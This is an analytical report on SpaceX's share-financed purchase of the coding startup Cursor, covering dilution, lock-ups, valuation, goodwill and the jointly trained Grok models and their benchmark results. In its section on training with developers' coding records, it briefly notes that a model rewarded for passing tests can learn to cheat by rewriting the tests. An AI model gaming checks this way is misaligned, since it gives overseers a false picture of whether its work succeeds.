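If employees receive all their stock units and exercise all their options, the total rises to about 3.5%, which matches Tully's estimate. The final figure will probably be somewhat lower, since employees who leave usually lose their unvested awards. SpaceX will also receive some cash when employees exercise their options.

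The effect on control was even smaller because the new shares are all Class A, and each has a tenth of the votes of a Class B share. Google listed 8.09 billion SpaceX shares, a figure that appears to include only Class A shares. If so, the new shares carry about 0.7% of the votes.

SpaceX's shareholders now own a slightly smaller part of a company that also includes Cursor. This dilution is a loss to them only if Cursor is worth less than the shares SpaceX issued to buy it.

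### Did the June rise in SpaceX's shares pay for Cursor?

When SpaceX announced the purchase, its shares had risen more than 56% from the $135 offer price in its listing, according to TechSpot's *SpaceX acquires AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). That implies a price of about $211 a share. SpaceX had briefly passed Amazon to become the world's fifth most valuable company.

Shareholders would have had this gain even if SpaceX had not bought Cursor, but a high share price could still have reduced the number of shares SpaceX had to give up. At $211 a share, it would have needed about 285 million shares and awards, compared with 444 million at the offer price.

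But the companies calculated the number of shares in August, when the average share price had apparently fallen to about $129, slightly below the offer price. SpaceX ended up owing about 465 million shares and awards, over 60% more than at the June price of $211 and about 5% more than at the offer price.

This conclusion would hold even if the $60 billion had covered only the 391 million shares for stock and vested units. The average would then have been about $153 a share, and most of the June gain would still have disappeared.

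Under the merger terms, SpaceX paid for Cursor entirely in new shares and awards, not with the $75 billion it raised in the listing. Barchart, a market data company, had reported in June that SpaceX did not expect to use that money. The only cash went to people who were owed a fraction of a share. It did not come from SpaceX, because the exchange agent had to combine the fractions, sell them on the stock market and divide the proceeds among those people.

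SpaceX paid some costs in cash, such as the fees for competition filings. But it acquired whatever remained of the $2.7 billion that Anysphere held in January, so the purchase probably increased its cash at first. Running Cursor and training models for it are separate expenses, which the money from the listing may well help cover.

### When the former shareholders can sell

Anysphere's former shareholders received about 390 million SpaceX shares, equal to about 70% of the number SpaceX sold in its June listing and more than four days of the stock's average trading volume. The share price could fall sharply if they all sold at once, but several restrictions prevent them from doing so.

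The first restriction on resale comes from securities law. Because SpaceX did not register the shares, holders need an exemption to sell them to the public. They will usually rely on Rule 144, an SEC rule for reselling unregistered stock. Under this rule, investors who don't control the company can sell after holding the shares for six months if SpaceX is up to date with its public reports. The shares date from 14 August 2026, so the earliest these investors can sell is 14 February 2027. After a full year, they can sell whether or not the reports are up to date.

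SpaceX could let them sell sooner by registering the shares for resale. The merger agreement mentions in passing a "Resale Registration Statement", so the companies had at least considered this.

In the letter of transmittal, the former shareholders also agreed to a lock-up, a promise not to sell for a set period. During the lock-up, SpaceX does not have to remove the markings that stop holders from transferring their shares, even if Rule 144 would allow a sale. SpaceX left the letter out of the public copy of the agreement, so the lock-up's length and any exceptions are unclear. If it lasts more than six months, it will delay sales beyond February.

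This lock-up is separate from the one that has applied to SpaceX's insiders since the June listing, which was about to start lifting in early August. Some of SpaceX's earlier shareholders could therefore sell before Anysphere's shareholders.

Some employees also agreed to give up part of their shares if they leave too early. SpaceX promised to register the shares behind employees' stock units and options as soon as practicable after closing. Once employees have earned those shares, they do not need to wait six months under Rule 144 before selling them, although other restrictions may still apply.

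The venture capital funds that backed Anysphere could also pass their SpaceX shares on to their own investors, as such funds often do instead of selling shares and distributing the cash. SpaceX agreed to give reasonable help with these transfers. The investors would still need a registration or an exemption before they could sell the shares to the public.

For at least the first few months, most former Cursor shareholders had to bear the risk of changes in SpaceX's share price. Andreessen Horowitz's stake of about $6 billion would lose about $600 million if the price fell by 10%. SpaceX's shares fell slightly on the day the merger closed, according to Webull's *How to Play SpaceX Stock*.

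## What the $60 billion price means and how it ranks

The merger agreement valued all ownership claims on Anysphere at $60 billion. As Nordqvist pointed out, this figure was neither a cash payment nor an enterprise value, which is the value of a company's equity plus its debt minus its cash. If someone pays $100,000 for a debt-free shop with $10,000 in the till, the shop's enterprise value is $90,000.

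At the end of January 2026, Anysphere had $3.1 billion of assets, including $2.7 billion of cash, and $550 million of liabilities. Subtracting the cash from the $60 billion price gives about $57.3 billion for the business itself. Counting all the liabilities as debt would raise that only to $57.9 billion, and some were probably unpaid bills or subscriptions that customers had paid for in advance. The balance sheet was more than six months old when the merger closed, so the exact enterprise value is uncertain, but it was probably within a billion or two of $57 billion.

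### The price as a multiple of revenue

SpaceX paid 20% more than the $50 billion at which investors were ready to value Cursor in April. A simple explanation is that buyers of whole companies usually pay more per share than investors who take a small stake, because they gain control, and 20% is an ordinary premium. Granda instead interpreted the extra $10 billion as a premium for guaranteeing that the joint model training would succeed, but nothing in the contracts, as SpaceX described them, guaranteed that.

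Cursor had no long record of profits, so investors compared its price with its annualized revenue. The table shows this comparison for each valuation since the start of 2025.

| Valuation | Value | Annualized revenue | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Series B, around January 2025 | $2.5 billion | $100 million | 25 |
| Series C, June 2025 | $9.9 billion | $500 million | 20 |
| Series D, November 2025 | $29.3 billion | $1 billion | 29 |
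| Planned round, April 2026 | $50 billion | $2 billion | 25 |
| SpaceX's option, April 2026 | $60 billion | $2 billion | 30 |
| SpaceX's purchase, on May 2026 revenue | $60 billion | $3 billion | 20 |

When SpaceX announced the purchase in June, Reuters cited company data for a lower revenue figure of about $2.6 billion, which Nordqvist used to calculate a multiple of 23. The two figures are compatible because the $2.6 billion covers only business customers and the $3 billion covers all customers. If both are from roughly the same month, individual subscribers were paying about $400 million a year, or 13% of the total. The multiple of 20 is more appropriate because SpaceX bought the whole company. Using the enterprise value lowers it to 19.

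All these multiples depend on Cursor's growth continuing. Set against estimated sales of $600 million for 2025, the price was 100 times revenue.

Cursor's valuation rose 24-fold in a year and a half but stayed between 20 and 30 times its revenue. SpaceX therefore paid roughly the same multiple of revenue as private investors had been paying. This is only modest support for the price, since many of the same funds invested in round after round and had an interest in a high valuation.

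The price also looks less extreme next to SpaceX's own valuation. SpaceX paid for Cursor with shares priced at an average of about $129, which valued SpaceX at roughly $1.7 trillion. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company...* (Gerut, 2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, or $58 billion at an annual rate. SpaceX was using shares valued at about 29 times revenue to buy a company valued at 20 times revenue. But the two companies don't earn the same profit on each dollar of revenue, and Cursor's profit is hard to establish.

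### How much of its revenue Cursor kept

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the direct costs of serving customers. These costs are small for most software companies, but Cursor had to pay to run a language model each time a developer used its product. Much of that money went to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

What SpaceX got for $60 billion depends heavily on Cursor's gross margin. SpaceX paid about 27 times gross profit if Cursor kept 75 cents of each dollar of revenue, and 80 times if it kept only 25 cents.

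SpaceX did not publish Cursor's margin or payments to model suppliers, either when it agreed to the purchase or when the deal closed. Tunguz noted that the filings up to June also included no count of users or customers. He said more disclosure was unlikely because SpaceX issued the shares privately. In a public share issue, or a purchase that needs a shareholder vote, the buyer often has to publish the target's accounts.

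The January balance sheet allows a rough estimate of Cursor's losses. Cursor's announced funding rounds total about $3.4 billion, but its assets exceeded its liabilities by only $2.55 billion. It had therefore lost roughly $0.8 billion since its founding, excluding share-based pay. The actual losses were smaller if some of the money raised went to early shareholders selling their shares, and larger if Cursor issued shares to buy other startups.

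Sales up to that point were perhaps $750 million, so Cursor had spent about two dollars for every dollar it took in. Salaries could explain only a small part of that spending, since Cursor had just over 300 employees at the end of 2025. Most of the rest probably went on computing and other companies' models, although the balance sheet doesn't separate the cost of serving customers from the cost of training Composer. The estimate stops in January, before revenue tripled and Cursor released its cheaper Composer 2 model, so margins may have been considerably better by the summer.

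### Where the deal ranks among technology acquisitions

The table compares Cursor with other large technology acquisitions, using equity value throughout. Below $50 billion it is a selection.

| Company bought | Buyer | Agreed | Value when agreed | Value at closing | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activision Blizzard | Microsoft | January 2022 | About $75 billion | $75.4 billion | Cash |
| EMC | Dell | October 2015 | $67 billion | About $58 billion | Cash and shares |
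| VMware | Broadcom | May 2022 | $61 billion | About $84 billion | Cash and shares |
| **Cursor** | SpaceX | June 2026 | $60 billion | $60 billion | Shares |
| Twitter | Elon Musk | April 2022 | $44 billion | $44 billion | Cash |
| SDL | JDS Uniphase | July 2000 | $41 billion | Less than half that | Shares |
| Xilinx | AMD | October 2020 | $35 billion | About $49 billion | Shares |
| Wiz | Google | March 2025 | $32 billion | $32 billion | Cash |

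Cursor ranks fourth in this group by value when agreed and third by value at closing, narrowly ahead of the data storage company EMC. The EMC deal lost value before it closed because Dell paid EMC's shareholders partly in shares that tracked the value of VMware, a software company EMC mostly owned, and those shares fell.

Share prices moved the other way in the VMware and Xilinx deals. AMD had promised Xilinx's shareholders a fixed number of AMD shares, so the rise in AMD's share price added about $14 billion to the deal's value. Cursor's price stayed at $60 billion because SpaceX had fixed the deal's value and let the number of shares vary.

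Published rankings often mix equity value with enterprise value, which adds debt and subtracts cash. Microsoft announced the Activision deal at $68.7 billion after subtracting Activision's net cash, and some reports put VMware at $69 billion because Broadcom also took on $8 billion of net debt. By enterprise value, Cursor is still fourth, at about $57 billion, but further behind third place. It is only slightly ahead of the game company Electronic Arts, which a group of investors agreed to buy in September 2025 for $55 billion including debt.

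Adjusting for inflation moves Cursor down to fifth, because SDL, which made lasers for optical networks, moves ahead of it. US consumer prices have risen by about 40% since Dell agreed to buy EMC, so that deal would come to more than $90 billion in 2026 money. They have risen by around 90% since July 2000, when JDS Uniphase agreed to pay $41 billion in shares for SDL, which makes that deal worth nearly $80 billion today. JDS Uniphase's shares lost more than half their value before the deal closed, so SDL's rank reflects dot-com bubble prices more than the value its shareholders received.

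Two much larger deals could also belong in the table. In one, AOL, then the leading American internet provider, agreed in January 2000 to buy Time Warner for about $165 billion in shares. Rankings of technology deals usually leave it out because Time Warner was a media company.

The other is SpaceX's own purchase of xAI in February 2026, which Granda put at $250 billion. Counting it would lower Cursor by one place on every measure. A good reason to exclude it is that Musk controlled both companies, so the price was not set by a buyer and a seller with opposing interests. A different price would mainly have moved value between the two companies' shareholders. Cursor's founders and investors, by contrast, had another offer and could have refused SpaceX's.

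### Is it the largest purchase of a venture-backed startup?

Most of the companies in the table had been publicly traded for years. Cursor was still a private, venture-backed company, and it ranks much higher among companies of that kind.

Simply Wall St's *SpaceX (SPCX) Takes Over A $60 Billion Coding Startup* called the Cursor purchase the second-largest venture-backed acquisition on record. The largest is presumably xAI, which had also raised money from venture funds. If xAI doesn't count because Musk was on both sides of that deal, Cursor comes first. The security company Wiz sold for $32 billion, a little over half as much. Facebook's purchase of the messaging service WhatsApp was worth about $22 billion when it closed in 2014, or around $30 billion in 2026 money.

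The claim that Cursor is the largest such purchase is therefore right for startups sold to an independent buyer, whether measured by equity value or enterprise value, and with or without adjusting for inflation. Simply Wall St alone is not a strong source for the ranking. It also said Cursor had "a substantial GPU fleet", which is hard to reconcile with SpaceX supplying the GPUs in the deal because Cursor didn't have enough.

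### Goodwill

After an acquisition, the buyer records the target's identifiable assets, such as cash, software and customer contracts, at what it estimates each would sell for, and subtracts the liabilities. If it paid more than the total, it records the difference as an asset called goodwill. Goodwill covers everything it paid for but can't list separately, including the staff's skills, expected growth and hoped-for gains from combining the two businesses, as well as any overpayment.

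SpaceX expected to record most of the price of Cursor as goodwill, according to Nordqvist. On Anysphere's January balance sheet, net assets were $2.55 billion, about 4% of the $60 billion price. SpaceX had to assign the rest to goodwill or to assets not on that balance sheet, such as Anysphere's technology, customer relationships and the Cursor name. Microsoft recorded about two-thirds of the price of Activision as goodwill, even though Activision owned decades of valuable games.

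The purchase price in SpaceX's accounts will also differ from $60 billion. Under US accounting rules, SpaceX must value the shares at the market price on the day of closing rather than the seven-day average in the merger agreement. The purchase price also includes only the part of employees' replacement stock units and options that they had earned before the merger. SpaceX records the rest as pay over the following years, as employees earn it. At $129 a share, the stock and vested units came to about $50.5 billion, so the accounting price at that share price would be between $50 billion and $60 billion.

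Suppose it was $54 billion, and SpaceX valued Cursor's technology, customers and name at $10 billion. Ignoring tax effects, goodwill would be about $41 billion:

$54 billion − $2.55 billion of net assets − $10 billion of other identifiable assets = $41.45 billion

The split affects later profits. SpaceX must write off technology and customer relationships as an expense over their expected lives. It doesn't write off goodwill this way, but it must check at least once a year whether the business is still worth its recorded value, and record a loss if it isn't. Recording such a loss takes no cash, but it is a public admission that the purchase has turned out worse than expected. If SpaceX assigned much value to the Cursor name, it will have to write that value off quickly, since it stopped using the name for the product three and a half months after closing.

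SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the third quarter is its first financial report to include Cursor, for the 48 days from 14 August to 30 September. It lists 13.58 billion shares in mid-October, about 400 million more than in late July. Nearly all of the increase came from shares issued to buy Anysphere. The first accounting for a purchase is normally provisional, and SpaceX has up to a year after closing to revise its estimates.

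SpaceX recorded no new goodwill from the xAI merger, because accounting rules treat a merger of two companies under the same control as a reorganisation and carry over the old book values. Its accounts will therefore show tens of billions of dollars of goodwill for Cursor but none from buying xAI, which it valued four times as highly. A future write-down could reveal that SpaceX overpaid for Cursor, but the accounts have no equivalent test for what it paid for xAI.

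The goodwill test may be weak even for Cursor, because companies test goodwill for a whole business unit rather than for each acquisition. If SpaceX puts Cursor in a unit that also rents out data centres, rising rental income could hide a decline in the coding business.

### The argument over whether Cursor was worth it

Granda made the sceptical case two days after SpaceX announced the option, before it published its prospectus. He thought 30 times revenue was "rich but not irrational" for a company with so much demand from businesses. His main concern was what the deal revealed about xAI, which had spent $13 billion on chips and data centres in 2025 and still, in his view, had no clear path to catching its rivals. He argued that SpaceX would not have needed to pay an outside team to train coding models on its computers if xAI's own models had been competitive.

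He concluded from this that SpaceX was betting, perhaps wrongly, that a lack of computing capacity was holding Cursor back, and that spending on AI would leave less money for Starship, its large new rocket, and Starlink, where it was already winning. He valued the rest of SpaceX at $1.5 trillion and regarded anything investors paid above that as mostly a premium for a good story. He also warned that SpaceX could drive away Cursor's users if it limited their choice of models.

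The argument about xAI's weakness was sound, and Musk conceded its main point. But that weakness explains why SpaceX wanted Cursor, and a company that is behind may have better reason to buy than one that is ahead. The argument about Starship and Starlink became weaker once SpaceX paid in shares, which took no cash from either. It still has some force, because SpaceX could have sold the same shares to investors and spent the proceeds on rockets.

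SpaceX's AI business has grown quickly since Granda wrote his note. Gerut reported that its revenue rose from $2.56 billion in the second quarter to $7.56 billion in the third, and that SpaceX as a whole made an operating profit of $2.79 billion. These figures are little help in judging the price of Cursor, however, because Anthropic's rent for computing capacity alone can account for $3.75 billion a quarter, and SpaceX would have received that without buying any company.

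*SpaceX*, a report by the investment research firm Morningstar, described the purchase as "more or less value-neutral", and Morningstar lowered its estimate of a SpaceX share's value from $63 to $62. The firm expected Cursor's staff to quickly make Grok better at coding and to bring in revenue from large companies, which would roughly offset the dilution from the new shares.

That judgement suggests that Cursor was worth far less than $60 billion, because Morningstar thought SpaceX's shares were worth less than half their market price. At Morningstar's value of $62 each, the 464.5 million shares and awards that SpaceX gave for Cursor come to about $29 billion. If the exchange was fair, Cursor was worth about $29 billion too, and SpaceX's shareholders did not lose by the deal.

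In its most optimistic scenario, the purchase raised the value of a SpaceX share from $154 to $169, which adds about $200 billion across the whole company. The two estimates differ so much because the deal's value depends heavily on whether SpaceX can turn Cursor into a much larger AI business.

Growth is the best argument for the price. SpaceX's shareholders could have invested elsewhere, so they should expect a return of perhaps 10% a year, which would require Cursor to be worth about $97 billion in five years. If investors then valued it at eight times its annual revenue, a good multiple for a large software company that is growing more slowly, Cursor would need revenue of about $12 billion, four times the rate of May 2026. That target is plausible for a company whose revenue had just tripled in six months. But it assumes that Cursor's margins come to resemble those of other software companies,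 and that Cursor keeps its customers while Anthropic and OpenAI sell competing tools.

Of Cursor's assets, those customers would have been the hardest for SpaceX to gain on its own. Granda put Cursor's daily users at more than a million in April, and SpaceX had very few business customers for Grok. The value of Cursor's customers depends on how likely they are to stay, and there is little evidence about that. Developers adopted Cursor within about two years, which suggests that they could leave just as quickly, although large organisations with contracts and approved software lists tend to move more slowly.

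The value of Cursor's data is harder to estimate. SpaceX expected to improve its models with records of developers at work, and that gain could in principle be worth more than everything Cursor earns from subscriptions. But SpaceX already had access to Cursor's data under the compute agreement. The purchase added a continuing supply under SpaceX's control, and neither company has published an estimate of what that is worth. Nordqvist found no forecast of cost savings or extra revenue in the closing filing or in Cursor's announcement.

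SpaceX could have tried to build a competitor instead, as Anthropic and OpenAI did with Claude Code and Codex. It could easily have afforded this. By the estimate above, Cursor had used up less than $1 billion of its investors' money by January, while SpaceX's capital spending was $19.6 billion in the third quarter alone. The $60 billion price looks extravagant for software alone, but a new product would have started without Cursor's users. SpaceXAI's own coding agent was still an early test version in May, when Cursor was taking in $3 billion a year. SpaceX was mainly paying to save time, which was worth most if the market for coding agents was about to settle on a few winners and much less if developers were going to keep switching.

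## Computing capacity, coding data and the jointly trained models

Under the April compute agreement, Cursor exchanged its coding data and expertise for time on SpaceX's computers. By the end of September the two companies had released three joint models: Grok 4.5, Grok 4.6 and Grok 4.7.

### How records of coding work can train a model

AI companies train language models in stages. In the first, called pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous amount of text and code. This produces a base model, which contains a great deal of knowledge but is not yet good at following instructions or working through long tasks. Coding records are most useful in the later stages, which use smaller, more carefully chosen datasets.

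According to Aixploria's *Grok V9-Medium*, Cursor's records cover edits across several files, reorganisations of large codebases, and exchanges in which developers accept, reject or change a model's suggestions. Suppose a developer asks Cursor to fix a function that averages a list of measurements but crashes when the list is empty. The first edit makes the function return 0, which the developer rejects because 0 looks like a real measurement. The second edit returns "no value". The developer accepts it, and the project's tests pass.

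A company can use this record in at least three ways. The simplest is imitation, in which the company shows the model the request and the original code, then adjusts the model to make the accepted edit a more likely answer.

It can also train a second model, called a reward model, to score edits the way developers would. A common formula turns two scores into a probability that a developer prefers the accepted edit:

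P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − r))

Here a is the score of the accepted edit and r is the score of the rejected one. P is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if the accepted edit scores 2 points higher. Training raises the accepted edit's score relative to the rejected one's. After many such examples, the reward model can grade edits that no developer has seen.

Finally, the company can turn the record into an exercise for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task repeatedly and learns from its results. The company puts the broken function back, has the model try to fix it eight times and runs the tests on each attempt. A pass scores 1 and a failure scores 0, so if two attempts pass and six fail, the average is 0.25. Training then makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely, since those scored 0.75 above average, and the steps in the failing attempts slightly less likely, since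 those scored 0.25 below.

This last method suits code because tests can grade thousands of attempts automatically, which no program can do as reliably for an essay or a business plan. But tests check only what their author thought of. In the example, a test that checked only for crashes would pass both edits, and only the developer's rejection shows that returning 0 was a mistake. Such rejections are the best reason to think Cursor's records were valuable to SpaceX. Any AI company can download public code and run its tests, but few can observe large numbers of developers choosing between edits.

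The records are also noisy, since developers sometimes accept bad code in a hurry or reject good code over its style. And a model rewarded for passing tests can learn to cheat, for example by rewriting the test.

### Cursor's Composer models

Cursor had used some of these methods before it worked with SpaceX. For Composer 2, the coding model it released shortly before the April deal, it took Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot that others can download and modify, and trained it further for coding instead of pretraining its own base model. Cursor acknowledged using Kimi only after the launch, so customers could not tell at launch how much of the model was Cursor's own work.

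Zhijian Jun's *Cursor Returns with Composer 2.5* reports that Cursor openly named Kimi K2.5 as the base model of the next version and gave benchmark scores comparable to those of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at a tenth of the cost. If Cursor's own figures are roughly right, it had come close to some of the best models of the spring without pretraining a model itself, so it needed SpaceX's computers less urgently than the April announcement suggested.

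A company that builds on someone else's base model can't choose the model's size or training data, and depends on the supplier to release new ones. According to PulseAugur's *Cursor and SpaceXAI train new AI model with 10x compute*, Cursor and SpaceXAI planned to train a much larger model from scratch at Colossus II, with ten times the computing power used for earlier models. It isn't clear which of the later releases, if any, was this model.

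Cursor also kept Composer. In Cursor's *Grok 4.6 is now Live!*, the company recommended it as the fast, cheap choice for everyday coding.

### Grok 4.5

SpaceXAI released Grok 4.5 on 8 July. It has 1.5 trillion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), three times as many as its predecessor. When SpaceXAI finished training the base model, Musk wrote in a post reproduced on Backlist that "a lot of Cursor data was added in supplementary training". A footnote in SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) confirms this, referring to "anonymized Cursor workflow data".

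Cursor's data was therefore added after the main pretraining. The pretraining data ended in January 2026, three months before the compute agreement, so SpaceX had probably settled the base model's design before the deal.

SpaceXAI trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of Nvidia GB300 chips, according to Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026). Cursor said Grok 4.5 was the first model it had built for more than software engineering. The chips came from the same pool that SpaceX rents to Anthropic and Google, and Axios' *Musk's SpaceXAI releases new model, Grok 4.5* noted that SpaceX might eventually have to choose between its own models and these customers. The companies had delayed the launch to make the model more efficient, according to an internal memo first reported by The Information and cited in Constantin's *SpaceXAI and Cursor's first joint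 AI model could ship today* (2026).

Grok 4.5's main strength was its efficiency. SpaceXAI charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens, compared with $5 and $25 for Claude Opus 4.8. Grok 4.5 also used fewer tokens. Artificial Analysis, which independently tests AI models, found that a coding task cost about $2.50 with Grok 4.5 in SpaceXAI's coding agent, compared with $5.07 with GPT-5.5 in Codex and $11.80 with Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code. On these tasks, Grok 4.5 performed as well as GPT-5.5 and slightly worse than Fable 5.

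Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) reports that Grok 4.5 scored 16 points higher than Grok 4.3 on the Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks. But the hallucination rate, or how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit that it doesn't know, rose from 25% to 54%.

Grok 4.5 scored 62% on DeepSWE, a benchmark of changes to real codebases, when each model ran in its own company's agent harness. It scored 53% on version 1.1, where all the models used the same neutral harness. Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each gained about three or four points between the two tests. The tasks also changed, so the comparison isn't clean, but it suggests that Grok 4.5 relied more than its rivals on its own company's harness.

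Cursor's own benchmark is poor evidence of Grok 4.5's performance because the model had an unfair advantage on it. An earlier copy of Cursor's codebase had accidentally ended up in the training data, according to a footnote in Cursor's launch post that Handy AI's *Model Drop* pointed out.

Handy AI and Forkast both criticised SpaceXAI for launching Grok 4.5 without a model card, which it published six days later. Forkast also dismissed Musk's "Opus-class" label as marketing that the benchmarks did not yet support. That is fair if "Opus" means Opus 4.8, which beat Grok 4.5 on DeepSWE 1.1 and several other tests. Musk's narrower comparison with Opus 4.7, quoted by The Information, is better supported. In SpaceXAI's card, Grok 4.5 beat Opus 4.7 by 62% to 40% on the first version of DeepSWE and narrowly on SWE-Bench Pro, another coding benchmark.

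### Grok 4.6

Grok 4.6 followed on 12 August, two days before SpaceX completed the purchase. SpaceXAI made it by training Grok 4.5 further instead of starting with a new base model. SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) again lists anonymized Cursor workflow data, along with engineering texts, model-generated examples and an improved training method. Grok 4.5 produced many of the worked solutions that Grok 4.6 learned from, and other models screened out the bad ones.

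Artificial Analysis (2026) scored Grok 4.6 at 61 on its index, five points above Grok 4.5, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and two points below the leader, Claude Opus 5. The price per token stayed the same, but the average cost of a task on the index rose from $0.31 to $0.84. Artificial Analysis seems to have adjusted the index between the two evaluations, so the increase is approximate.

The table gives the coding results from SpaceXAI's card, with both Grok models at their "high" setting for how long they reason. The top rival score on CursorBench comes from tbreak (2026), a technology news site.

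| Benchmark | Who ran it | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 | Best rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 3.2 | Cursor | 66.7% | 69.9% | Fable 5, 70.5% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Cognition | 56.6% | 61.3% | Fable 5, 64.9% |
| APEX-SWE | Mercor | 53.6% | 56.4% | Opus 5, 63.7% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Datacurve | 54.0% | 65.9% | Opus 5, 74.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Harbor | 15.7% | 26.0% | Opus 5, 43.5% |
| SWE-Marathon 1.1 | Abundant AI | 29.4% | 31.9% | Opus 5, 50.0% |

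At its highest setting, Grok 4.6 ranked first on CursorBench with 70.8%. It ranked between third and sixth on the five coding tests that other companies ran. A model trained on records from Cursor should do well on tasks modelled on work in Cursor, so its CursorBench score overstates its general ability. The advantage is still useful to people who work in Cursor.

Results on SWE-Marathon, which tests very long engineering tasks, also show how easily a model can lose its lead. In July SpaceXAI reported that Grok 4.5 had beaten every other model on the benchmark, with 29% against 26% for Opus 4.8. On the revised version in August, Grok 4.5 scored 29% again and Opus 4.8 scored 49%.

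tbreak cited VentureBeat's view that the results showed a substantial upgrade over Grok 4.5 more clearly than superiority over rivals. The table supports that, although tbreak's own claim that Grok 4.6 nearly doubled its predecessor's scores on DeepSWE and Terminal-Bench is too strong. The scores rose by about a fifth and two-thirds.

### Grok 4.7

In August Musk predicted that Grok 4.7 would arrive in three to four weeks and "exceed all current models", according to Axios' *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026). The model came out on 21 September, more than five weeks after his prediction.

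Cursor took part in this model too. In Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7*, the company wrote that it had trained the model jointly with SpaceXAI on a new, larger base. The reinforcement learning run was longer than for Grok 4.6 and concentrated on problems that take many hours. SpaceXAI's *Introducing Grok 4.7* (2026) describes the same changes without mentioning Cursor's data. It gives these scores:

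| Benchmark | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 (coding) | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 (coding) | 71.0% | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (long terminal tasks) | 38.0% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| EEBench (electrical engineering) | 64.0% | 53.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
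| HealthBench Professional (clinical reasoning) | 56.7% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |

Musk's prediction was wrong even by these figures. GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already available in August, beat Grok 4.7 on two of the six tests. But Grok 4.7 was a strong model, and it led clearly in electrical engineering and legal work.

The table makes the improvement over Grok 4.6 look larger than it was, because SpaceXAI mostly ran Grok 4.7 at its highest reasoning setting and Grok 4.6 one step lower. On EEBench, Grok 4.6 had scored 60% at the highest setting, so the gain at the same setting was 4 points, not 11. SpaceXAI also used GPT-5.6 Sol as OpenAI's entry in the main comparison, although the newer GPT-6 Astra was already out. It included Astra in a separate chart of professional office tasks, where Grok 4.7 scored higher.

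When the purchase closed, Cursor promised customers "more capable models at lower cost". Grok 4.7 was more capable and kept the same price per token, but it wrote much more text while working. Digital Matters' *Grok 4.7* (2026), citing Artificial Analysis, reported that the model cost about 47% more per task than Grok 4.6 at the same setting.

### The joint models against the leaders in December

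In late October Artificial Analysis rebuilt its index with harder tests, and the joint models' position looked much weaker. Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 58, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 57 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 55. Anthropic and OpenAI held the top five places, so no Grok model was among them. Google's Gemini 4 Argon came next with 50. In November Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took first place, and a new OpenAI model from the GPT-6.2 release ranked second (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

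Grok 4.6 scored 31 on the rebuilt index in early December, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*, compared with a median of 43 for models in its price range. The new tests are harder for every model, so its fall from 61 does not mean that it became worse. Its gap with the leader is more informative, and it grew from 2 points in August to 27 against October's leader. Some of that gap comes from newer competitors and some from tests that are especially hard for older models. On the new version of FrontierCode, which measures whether a project's maintainers would accept the code, Grok 4.6 scored 20% and Opus 5.5 scored 46%.

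Grok's cost advantage had also shrunk. At its highest setting, Grok 4.6 cost $4.68 per task on the new index, while GPT-6.1 Sol scored 24 points higher at $1.27 per task. Grok 4.7 is better than Grok 4.6 and would presumably score higher. In December, Artificial Analysis still recommended Grok 4.7 as the newer release, so SpaceXAI and Cursor had apparently gone more than two months without a new joint model, while Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had all released new models.

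### Whose code can SpaceX train on?

EU law requires AI companies to publish an outline of their training data. SpaceXAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026), updated for Grok 4.6, lists public web pages, posts on X, licensed material, conversations with Grok and anonymized Cursor workflow data. The company excludes posts by X users who have opted out, and it uses conversations with Grok subject to users' privacy settings and opt-outs. The summary gives no similar explanation for Cursor data, so readers cannot tell from it which Cursor customers' work went into the model.

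Before the deal, Cursor promised that neither it nor its model suppliers would train on the code of customers who turned on a setting called Privacy Mode. If the setting was off, Cursor could store prompts, edits and pieces of code and use them for training. Assuming Cursor applied the same rule to the data it gave SpaceX, the Cursor records used to train Grok came only from customers who had left Privacy Mode off.

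This probably makes the data less representative than Cursor's customer list suggests. Large companies are the most likely to insist on privacy, and businesses supplied nearly nine-tenths of Cursor's revenue. The highest-paying customers may therefore contribute the least training data. Their codebases are often old, large and private, and a model can't learn about that kind of code from public sources.

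Removing names and account details from a record is fairly easy, but "anonymized" code can still identify its owner through product names, comments or internal web addresses. SpaceXAI describes filters that reduce the amount of personal information in its training data, but these might not remove a company's trade secrets, which may contain no personal information.

SpaceXAI used data from no later than June 2026 for Grok 4.6, so the records of developers' work in Cursor that went into it all date from before the purchase closed, when Anysphere was still an independent company. Cursor announced no change to its data terms in its statement at closing, but SpaceX now controls those terms. Under the April agreement, SpaceX could use only data that Anysphere chose to supply and had its customers' permission to share. It can now decide what terms Cursor asks new customers to accept.

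### How much of the improvement came from the deal?

After April, Grok gained 23 points in two releases on the index that Artificial Analysis used in August. This moved SpaceXAI from well behind the leading companies to within two points of the top. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement was due to Cursor.

The jump from Grok 4.3 to Grok 4.5 is weak evidence of Cursor's contribution because SpaceXAI tripled the model's size at the same time as it added Cursor's data and expertise. Larger models usually perform better, and SpaceX could have trained one without Cursor. Artificial Analysis observed that the rise in both knowledge and hallucinations is typical of a larger model.

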